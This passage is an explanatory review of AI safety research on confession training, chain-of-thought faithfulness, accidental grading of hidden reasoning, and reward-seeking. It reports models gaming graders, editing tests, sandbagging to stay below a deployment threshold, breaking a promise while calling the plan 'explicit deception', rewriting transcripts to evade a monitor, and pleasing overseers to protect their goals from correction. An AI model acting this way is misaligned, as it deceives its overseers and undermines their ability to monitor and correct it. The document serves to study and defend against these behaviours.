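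The same arithmetic can favour silence. Suppose the judge would overlook a subtle cheat 98% of the time, but the cheat is complicated enough that the judge would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. A model would then earn 0.98 on average by staying silent and 0.9 by confessing. A model might also confess to several trivial faults and leave out the serious one. The argument is therefore most convincing for crude misconduct, which a developer has the best chance of catching by other means.

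OpenAI tested the argument by having the same weak judge grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, so the judge became less accurate about the answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all its failures. This is direct evidence against the new-audience objection, because the model had learned to fool the same judge with its answers. However, a wrong word count is easy to verify once the model has pointed it out. The experiment didn't test misconduct that is hard to recognise even after an honest explanation.

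Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. In 1,000 answers, 44 unconfessed violations would be about 9% of the total if 500 answers broke the rules, but 22% if only 200 did. OpenAI attributes almost all the unconfessed violations to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Confessions also worked when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they might remain useful if written reasoning becomes less informative.

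Models disclose some problems without this training. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the final reports of 44 model versions on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. After correcting for errors in its keyword search, the paper estimates that about 83% of reports mentioned the conflict when the agent hadn't cheated, compared with about 51% when it had. The study can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but it suggests that models are less likely to disclose problems in ordinary reports when they have cheated.

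In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported on a newer and somewhat better training run. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely to identify the misconduct as a failure in its confession instead of saying it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since it already rarely reported misconduct falsely.

Results got worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had been told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid crossing the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. Still, a developer would very much want to know the motive, because it distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary poor performance.

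They also compared confessions with hidden reasoning as evidence for a monitor. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession, though some of the tests were about the influence of hints, which confessions aren't designed to cover because they report broken instructions. In other cases the confession helped. A confession is mostly limited to the questions the developer thought to ask, while the reasoning may reveal a problem nobody anticipated.

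A model could also score well with an honesty grader by confessing to things it hadn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model, falsely admitted to each of four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted fault produced a specific and sinister-sounding confession, and the wording of the question largely determined its details. None of these models had received OpenAI's confession training, which rewards accurate reports and not just admissions, but the results show why a developer should check a confession against what the model actually did.

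### Training a model to state what influenced it

Other researchers train models to name, in their reasoning, whatever swayed the answer. They usually test this with planted hints, or cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the cue changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, started with cases in which a cue had changed a small Llama model's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. They had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, then fine-tuned the Llama model on the edited examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a deliberately flawed reward function that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers the cues suggested.

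The model learned to follow the cues more than 99% of the time with or without the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning made it much more likely to acknowledge them. On cues that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, the fine-tuned model followed a cue without acknowledging it in 6% of answers, compared with 88% for the untreated model. The figure was 99% for a model that the researchers had first trained to ignore cues, so trying to suppress the behaviour made it harder to detect once the flawed reward brought it back.

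No grader read the reasoning during this reinforcement learning. Yet the rate at which the model acknowledged the unfamiliar cues, which fine-tuning had raised from 8% to 43%, rose to 94%. Turpin and colleagues had expected something like this. If a model already tends to reason openly toward the cued answer, rewarding that answer also reinforces the open reasoning. The effect of answer-only grading on the reasoning therefore depends a good deal on how the model already reasons when the grading begins.

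*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tests the reasoning with a second model, the simulator. The simulator sees a question with a cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so both falsely claiming to have followed the cue and failing to mention a decisive cue can count against the model.

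In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut their husband was saving, and says they don't think it was. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning played down the offence and concluded that it wasn't wrong. After training, the model reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It gave the same sycophantic answer, but a reader could now see why.

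On a set of logic problems, the share of decisive cues that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate is the most useful evidence on the new-audience objection, because a model that had merely learned to blame cues to look candid would have caused far more false alarms. Tailoring the reasoning to the simulator wouldn't help either, because the score depends on what the model actually answers when the cue is removed.

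A model could still raise its score by making its answers easier to predict instead of explaining them better, and in two of eight comparisons the improvement came from the answers. Both comparisons used varied rewordings of the questions in place of cues, and gains in that setting were only about two percentage points. Training on one kind of altered question didn't carry over to the other. The method also helped little with cues that argued against an option, raising a combined score for detecting real influences and avoiding false alarms only from 53% to 57%. The models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to examine their own reasoning in general.

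Hase and Potts got their best results by rewriting unfaithful reasoning and training on the corrected text. This method reached a combined score of 81% on unfamiliar cues, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone, which also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187.

Both methods require researchers to know what kind of influence they are looking for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tried to do without that knowledge. In one of their tasks, a model compared a response from Google's Gemini with one from Anthropic's Claude. People had liked the two responses equally, but the model's reward was biased towards Gemini. The model's reasoning rarely discussed this bias. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor reading the reasoning caught only 18% of the cases in which a model exploited a faulty reward.

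Their remedy begins after a first training run, when a language model looks at high- and low-scoring outputs and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most improves an untrained model's score. They then restart training with the description in half of the prompts, but update the model as if the description had not been there. The model learns to state the description in its reasoning unprompted. Exploitation became only slightly less common, but the monitor then caught 85% of it.

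This method is more vulnerable to the new-audience objection than the others, because nothing in its reward checks whether the stated influence is real. A sentence about the reward gets reinforced if high scores tend to follow it. Yan and Hewitt tested whether the new reasoning could steer an untrained model. In programming, it led that model to exploit the reward 28 percentage points more often than the old reasoning had, so the statements could affect behaviour. In the other two tasks, the old reasoning already had a strong effect, so the test was inconclusive.

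The method also caused false alarms. When the researchers applied it to models with a correct reward, the monitor began to flag some of their reasoning. The worst case was the comparison of Gemini and Claude, where the correct reward favoured an even score because people had liked both responses equally. The inferred description called for scores as close as possible to a tie "regardless of response quality". A model that repeated this in its reasoning was doing its job properly, but the monitor flagged it as pursuing some other goal.

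## When companies graded hidden reasoning by mistake

Every method that treats the reasoning and the answer differently depends on the developer controlling what each grader reads. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that graders had scored the hidden reasoning of several of their leading models by mistake. Most of these accidents lack a clean comparison because they weren't designed as experiments. But they happened in full-scale training runs, and the pressure on the reasoning was weak and unintended, which is the kind a careful company is most likely to apply.

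### Leaks at Anthropic

The earliest known case involved Claude Opus 4, the main subject of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which assessed the danger of sabotage by the company's models. METR reviewed the assessment and asked Anthropic's staff follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, which helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training might make reasoning harder to monitor. According to Redwood Research, graders had been able to read Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic's priorities on preventing this were unclear.

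The next case was a technical error, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Redwood says the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this could plausibly have changed the model's behaviour, because the last part of training can be particularly influential.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. The code that calculated rewards could read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

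The reasoning could have changed the reward in 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in far fewer. For example, a program that checks the total in a spreadsheet returns the same score whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But in some cases the exposed reasoning also reached reward models trained on people's preferences. A reward model might well mark down an attempt whose reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, even if the spreadsheet is correct.

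Anthropic also describes a smaller exception to its rule against training on reasoning. It fine-tuned Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, and the filters that selected some of those transcripts had access to the reasoning. Filtering examples this way has much the same effect as grading them.

Anthropic later found more leaks. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's revised estimates from August 2026, which cover several newer models. The last column below shows the chance that a person inspecting 100 randomly chosen episodes would find at least one leak.

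| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning (at least) | Chance of finding a leak in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the original 8%, perhaps partly because the August estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. The estimates are also lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found others. Webull, a trading platform that summarised the August report for investors, says Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

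### Checking whether the reward moves

Redwood argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort. It guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Someone who inspected the exact input to the reward calculation in 100 random episodes would probably have seen the problem, provided they knew that reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that a sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000.

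Inspecting a sample of episodes can easily miss rare leaks. If one episode in 10,000 is exposed, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including an exposed one, and a reviewer would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance. A company also may not have a representative sample to inspect before it has trained its first model on a new set of tasks.

Redwood therefore suggests an automated audit. The auditor takes a finished attempt, with its prompt x, reasoning c and answer y, and replaces the reasoning with a different text c′ while leaving everything else alone. The auditor then runs the reward calculation on both versions and takes the difference:

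D = R(x, c′, y) − R(x, c, y)

If the grader has no access to the reasoning, D should be zero apart from random variation in the scores. In the bug-fix example, an auditor could keep the two-line fix and the report that all tests passed, but change the reasoning from "I'll say they passed" to "I'll check that they pass." If the score rises from six to eight, the grader must be responding to the reasoning, because nothing else changed.

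Language models used as graders often give the same text slightly different scores, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison. Suppose this random variation has a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale. With 200 original and 200 altered attempts, the uncertainty in the average difference is about 0.1 points, so an average effect of half a point would be obvious. But if the reasoning shifts the score by one point in only 1% of attempts, the average effect is 0.01 points, and the auditor would need around 80,000 attempts in each group to distinguish it from noise.

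An auditor should include some replacement text that a grader would be likely to punish, because swapping one harmless chain of thought for another wouldn't expose a grader that responds only to admissions of misconduct. The audit also has to cover each type of task, since one team's grader may be properly isolated while another's isn't. Even then, the audit can detect only direct grading, not spillover, because a grader that reads only the answer gives the same score whichever reasoning the auditor inserts.

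Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for faulty tasks would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, but they describe little work compared with training a leading model.

Another bug at Anthropic broke a different separation, between a model's conduct and its report on that conduct. Anthropic had prepared fine-tuning examples with bad behaviour already written into the transcript, intending the model to learn only to report it. According to thezvi, the bug gave full weight to everything the assistant had written in those examples. For a prompt x, bad behaviour b and report k, training should have followed only the gradient of log p(k | x, b), but it also followed the gradient of log p(b | x). The model therefore learned to misbehave as well as to report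 the misbehaviour.

The early version trained on these examples was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview, at a comparable stage, to continue harmful behaviour that someone had started on its behalf. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic restarted training from a point before the faulty examples when it made Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This problem was easier to diagnose than exposed reasoning because the damage was visible in the model's behaviour.

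### Did the leak change Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic first reported the 8% error, it didn't know whether the leak had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thought some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets was plausible. Some evidence for this came from SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models.

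According to thezvi, Anthropic believed by August that the leaks had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. This is the most direct statement by a developer that accidental grading harmed a model in use.

The published test results only partly support the idea that the leaks taught the model a general skill at concealment. On a second test with secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. Anthropic considers this test closer to how its own staff use the models. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping the secret. A general skill would probably have produced more consistent results.

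Mythos Preview was also more capable than its predecessors, so it might have become better at SHADE-Arena without any leak. Anthropic names two other influences that could have made its reasoning less open. The model had learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, and this imitation goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Its messages to users, which graders could legitimately score, also sometimes contained text resembling its hidden reasoning. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's training was affecting its models' reasoning in this second way. To separate these causes, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos Preview with a version trained the same way but without the leaks.

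Anthropic had some evidence against a more drastic change, in which the model would reason in a private code. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on such a code there. But this test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out anything the model has learned not to mention.

The company had little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete account of how the model thinks, and its safety case relied on a narrower claim. If a subject is missing from the text, the model probably isn't benefiting from long step-by-step reasoning about it. This claim covers only reasoning the model needs, so it gives less protection against acts that take little thought, such as subtly underperforming on a task.

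A stress test of Anthropic's training monitor shows why even accidental pressure matters. The monitor checks training episodes for misconduct, and its verdicts don't affect the reward. Researchers took transcripts of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so the cheating would be harder to detect. With one attempt, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every type of cheat often enough to raise a serious alarm. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's explanations, the model got about 40% of the cheats below that threshold.

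Anthropic considered the repeated version of the stress test unrealistic because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor. That is reasonable as long as the monitor stays separate from training, but Anthropic's staff had also wrongly believed that the reward code couldn't read the reasoning. The reward code was a different system from the monitor and had a different purpose, so the stress test doesn't measure the effects of those leaks.

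### OpenAI's comparison

In its review of Anthropic's errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in preventing optimisation against its models' reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to detect graders with access to reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake. It showed Redwood an early draft of its analysis, revised the draft in response to criticism, and published it in May 2026.

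The graders were language models. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used the affected grader on 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts with all their reasoning and actions). GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. OpenAI investigated whether access to the reasoning had changed the graders' scores, and whether training on those scores had changed the models.

For the first link, it compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. According to Redwood Research, the two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, so seeing the reasoning made about as much difference as a small change to the prompt.

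For the second, OpenAI tracked its monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. The evidence on Mythos Preview doesn't include this kind of comparison.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put varying amounts of pressure on reasoning. All but one of them applied pressure to more samples than accidental grading had affected in any released model's training, yet they didn't change the properties the researchers were examining. Redwood found this evidence compelling for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It was less sure about other properties, because training may change some features of a text much faster than others.

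News of the grading raised concern about deploying these models, and Redwood concluded that the investigation removed 80% of that added concern. For instance, if a reviewer had put the chance of some serious failure at 2% and raised it to 3% on hearing about the grading, OpenAI's evidence would bring it back down to 2.2%. The evidence was persuasive because it ruled out a large effect, which had been quite plausible beforehand. If the reasoning had strongly influenced the graders, or if the models had become generally hard to monitor, at least one of the tests should have shown it.

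### Fifteen trajectories in a million

The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for those tests to detect. In Redwood's main example, a model mentions a misaligned goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader gives those trajectories a worse score and ignores the reasoning in all the others. Over training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal, but its reasoning is otherwise unchanged.

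Out of a million trajectories, the affected grader scores 1.5%, or 15,000. The model mentions its goal in 0.1% of those, which is 15. The affected share of all training is therefore 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, through a slip in the multiplication.)

OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. Redwood thinks it plausible that two graders without access to the hidden reasoning disagree about 3% of the time when their prompts differ slightly. That would be 30 disagreements in 1,000 transcripts, and the penalty for mentioning power would add one more. The monitorability score would also miss it, because it measures other behaviours, which the model would still describe as openly as before.

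Even so few penalties could change the model. Suppose each penalty is one point. A chain of thought that mentions the goal is penalized only when the affected grader scores that trajectory, which happens 1.5% of the time, so it loses 1 × 0.015 = 0.015 points on average. This is the penalty term λ × m(c) in the earlier equation for the value of a chain of thought, and it is zero for a chain of thought that leaves the goal out. The other 98.5% of training doesn't offset the penalty, because the graders there can't read the reasoning.

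Because the mentions are rare, a test can miss the effect, but the model also learns more slowly, since training can penalise a mention only when the model makes one. The result depends on how much training there is. Redwood suggests that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens, of which 15 in a million would be 150 million. It believes OpenAI may do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the total used in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount, which is commercially sensitive.

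Redwood also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood assumes that the effect of weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual spread in rewards, training on ten million trajectories would then change the reasoning about as much as training on 1,000 in which the reasoning alone determined the score. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says that teams at the leading companies probably know much more about it. It expects broad, weak pressure to show up in the monitorability score if it did dangerous damage, so the rare omission is the harder case.

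There are good reasons to doubt that the omission happened. OpenAI's staff, or the models that search training transcripts for anomalies, would probably have noticed if a model had mentioned seeking power once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or of other concerning things, at perhaps 3%.

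Even in that scenario, monitoring would keep much of its value, because the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging that required planning. But the developer would lose the early warning provided by occasional remarks that showed the model had a bad goal before it acted on it. That loss matters most for harmful acts the model can carry out without writing anything down, and for later models trained on its outputs.

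Redwood suggests two ways to narrow the uncertainty. OpenAI could repeat its experiments on deliberate pressure, this time studying rare admissions of misaligned tendencies. It could also publish the average difference in scores between graders that can and can't see the hidden reasoning, divided by the usual spread in rewards. Agreement rates don't show the size of the difference, because two graders who disagree may be one point apart or nine.

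A reader's trust in OpenAI also affects how reassuring the investigation is. Redwood struggled to assess some central claims in the draft until OpenAI added answers to its most important questions. Redwood finds OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable if the remaining gaps all have innocent explanations, and somewhat less convincing if a reader sets aside every claim made without published evidence. It considers the analysis "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure the public, and says OpenAI would have to share more information to convince such a reader.

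## Whether models still learn to please the grader

Even if a developer finds and fixes every such leak, so that no grader ever sees the hidden reasoning, a model can still learn to give graders what they like, because they still score its public answer. Supporters of ungraded reasoning expect the reasoning to reveal this habit, but the incentive argument doesn't show that leaving it ungraded would prevent the habit.

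If the reasoning isn't graded, the earlier equation for the value of a chain of thought loses the monitor's penalty but keeps Q(c), the average reward of the answers that follow. Suppose the tests accept the code the user wants in 95 of 100 coding tasks, and accept only code the user doesn't want in the other five. A model that always writes what the user wants earns 95 points, and one that always writes what passes the tests earns 100. Training therefore favours reasoning that starts from what the tests will check. With a perfect grader, both models would earn 100, so training still wouldn't favour the one that writes what the user wants.

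OpenAI's coding agent, which described its growing habit of cheating in its ungraded reasoning, was an early example.

### Reward-seeking and how it shows

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it chooses actions because it believes a grader will score them well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a grader as anything that scores or checks the model, including a test before release or a monitor during use. The study treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary with the setting. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because that resembles its training, but hardly at all in conversation.

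Reward hacking is narrower than reward-seeking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is exploiting its reward, but it may do so from habit, without any idea that a grader exists. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave faultlessly as long as it believes good behaviour scores well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

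Reasoning about graders is common in some settings. On tests designed to bring it out, two versions of o3 from different points in training wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must therefore have come without any written thought about the grader, so even reasoning that looked candid didn't reveal every attempt to please the grader.

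Anthropic's research on its models' internal activations supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues recount that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

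### Changing what a model believes

A researcher could test whether a model's behaviour depends on its grader by stating in the prompt what the grader wants and seeing whether the model complies. But capable models often recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different things, and submitted the code the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, so what looked like loyalty to users was an attempt to please the grader.

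Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on invented articles, memos, textbooks and transcripts that treat some false claim as true. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or around ten million tokens, for each claim. The documents described what someone rewards or prefers but never how AI models respond, because a model might copy behaviour it had read about.

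Most of the claims concerned harmless style choices in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If documents teach a model that its grader likes double quotes and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Models did make this kind of inference in early trials. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

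To remove this ambiguity, the researchers gave the grader an opponent. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

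If the copies use double quotes in 70% and 40% of programs, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always follows users would have a negative gap. To calculate averages, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a habit that already appears 98% of the time can barely increase. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 95% to 98%.

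They then checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. On one of the style choices, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The version trained to please users was a weaker check, because it leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training only partly overcame it.

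### The broken promise

The main experiment used four snapshots, or checkpoints, of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different sets of documents. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

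Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model increased relative to that of each of the three other parties between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The differences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but much less certain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

Quotation marks are a safe way to measure the tendency, but a model that changes them to suit a grader is little cause for concern, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. Some copies of the model read documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Others read that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

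In the test that followed, a supervisor made the model promise never to use a certain file-editing tool. The model needed that tool to complete its programming task, so it could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
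| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader valued honesty. Even then, it was going against its developer's stated wishes, because in the documents describing that grader, the developer's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty in that condition is therefore weak evidence of good character.

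The early version's figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents brought its promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably by discussing honesty and promises at such length. This affects the overall rate more than the difference between the two sets, though, and the same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to a regulator. In that test, beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's answers but a large effect on the late version's.

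The late version often stated the choice openly in its reasoning. In one attempt, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, concluded that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and called its own plan "explicit deception". It then made the promise and broke it, although a developer reading its reasoning would learn exactly what had gone wrong.

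The experiment didn't compare graded with ungraded reasoning, so it can't show how much either policy contributes to reward-seeking. A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, without grading the process separately, and both models learned to edit the tests.

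Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about programming style. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to exploit its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. The figures fit Redwood's independent impression that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi.

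Redwood's results are direct evidence against the claim that leaving reasoning ungraded prevents models from learning to please the grader. Its training did not grade the reasoning, and the models still became more responsive to the grader's preferences. Both models had flawed tests to exploit, however, so a developer with better tests might see a smaller effect.

### No effect in Olmo 3

Evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 and did not replicate it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced this open model family in November 2025, along with its full training process. Ai2 published versions from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training stage in which programs check the answers, so the same kind of comparison could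 be run without access to a company's private checkpoints.

One possible reason is the amount of training. OpenAI probably put far more reinforcement learning into o3 than Ai2 put into Olmo 3, and the o3 gaps were smaller early in the run. If so, Olmo 3 might resemble o3 at that early stage.

The order of training also differs. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo had already learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers before RLVR began. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) tracked how often Olmo remarks that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% after the initial training on text. It rose sharply when Olmo learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply when it learned from the preference pairs, and rose again during RLVR. The rate roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in about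 three more weeks of RLVR.

RLVR made Olmo more likely to mention being tested, but vigji found no sign that it made the model side with the grader. A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its answers to suit the grader. The preference training may have weakened the link between noticing a test and changing answers, but nobody has checked.

The other possibility is that Olmo does seek reward and the method missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor setup. Models could recite the planted facts when asked but still fail to use them during a task. The method also assumes that the model has its own concept of each party in the documents. "OpenAI Leadership" means something to a model from OpenAI but perhaps little to Kimi,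 whose gap was small even after it had learned to edit tests.

OpenAI retrained all of o3's weights on the documents, while vigji published adapters. This difference seems less important because Højmark and colleagues also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps.

A better check would be to apply the method to a version of Olmo that is known to have learned to exploit its grader, such as the Olmo-3-32B models that learned to exploit flaws in their tests during the KL penalty experiments. The null result would be much more convincing if the documents revealed a large gap in those models and none in the ordinary one. If they revealed no gap in either, the method probably doesn't work on Olmo.

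The method may also stop working over time. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the study, wondered whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use it in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the documents. The researchers also worry that more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

### Reasoning about training itself

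A model that reasons about its grader can also reason about how the grade will affect it. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026) covers the wider category of metagaming, which is reasoning about tests or oversight that lie outside the scenario in the prompt. According to Apollo Research's description of the findings, metagaming increased in many different settings while o3 and newer OpenAI models were being trained for capability. A model that metagames isn't necessarily seeking reward, since it could notice a grader and ignore it. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards, or about whether there is a grader.

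In principle, a model could also try to influence its own training. For example, a model that values honesty might give the answer it thinks the grader expects, instead of the one it believes is right, so that training doesn't make it less honest.

That reasoning would be a roughly correct account of how training works. Suppose the answer key is wrong, and out of sixteen attempts, twelve give the expected answer and receive a reward of 1, while four give the honest answer and receive 0. Under DeepSeek's formula, each expected answer scores about +0.6 and each honest one about −1.7. The update makes the honest answers less likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. A model that valued its honesty could avoid that update by giving the expected answer.

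But the expected answer earns a positive score, so training also reinforces the reasoning behind it, including any decision to write what the grader wants instead of what is true. A model that repeatedly used this plan to protect its honesty would get a lot of practice at being dishonest.

A model with bad goals could also please its grader to protect those goals from correction, so it matters why a model does this. It may want a high score for its own sake, or use the score to protect something else, such as its present goals or its chance of influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't separate the two, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while it is present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list of research questions from the same project, says there is most reason to expect reward-seeking to make a model harder to correct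 when the model pleases its overseers now to accomplish something later. Such a model would have a reason to stop pleasing its overseers once they could no longer change it.

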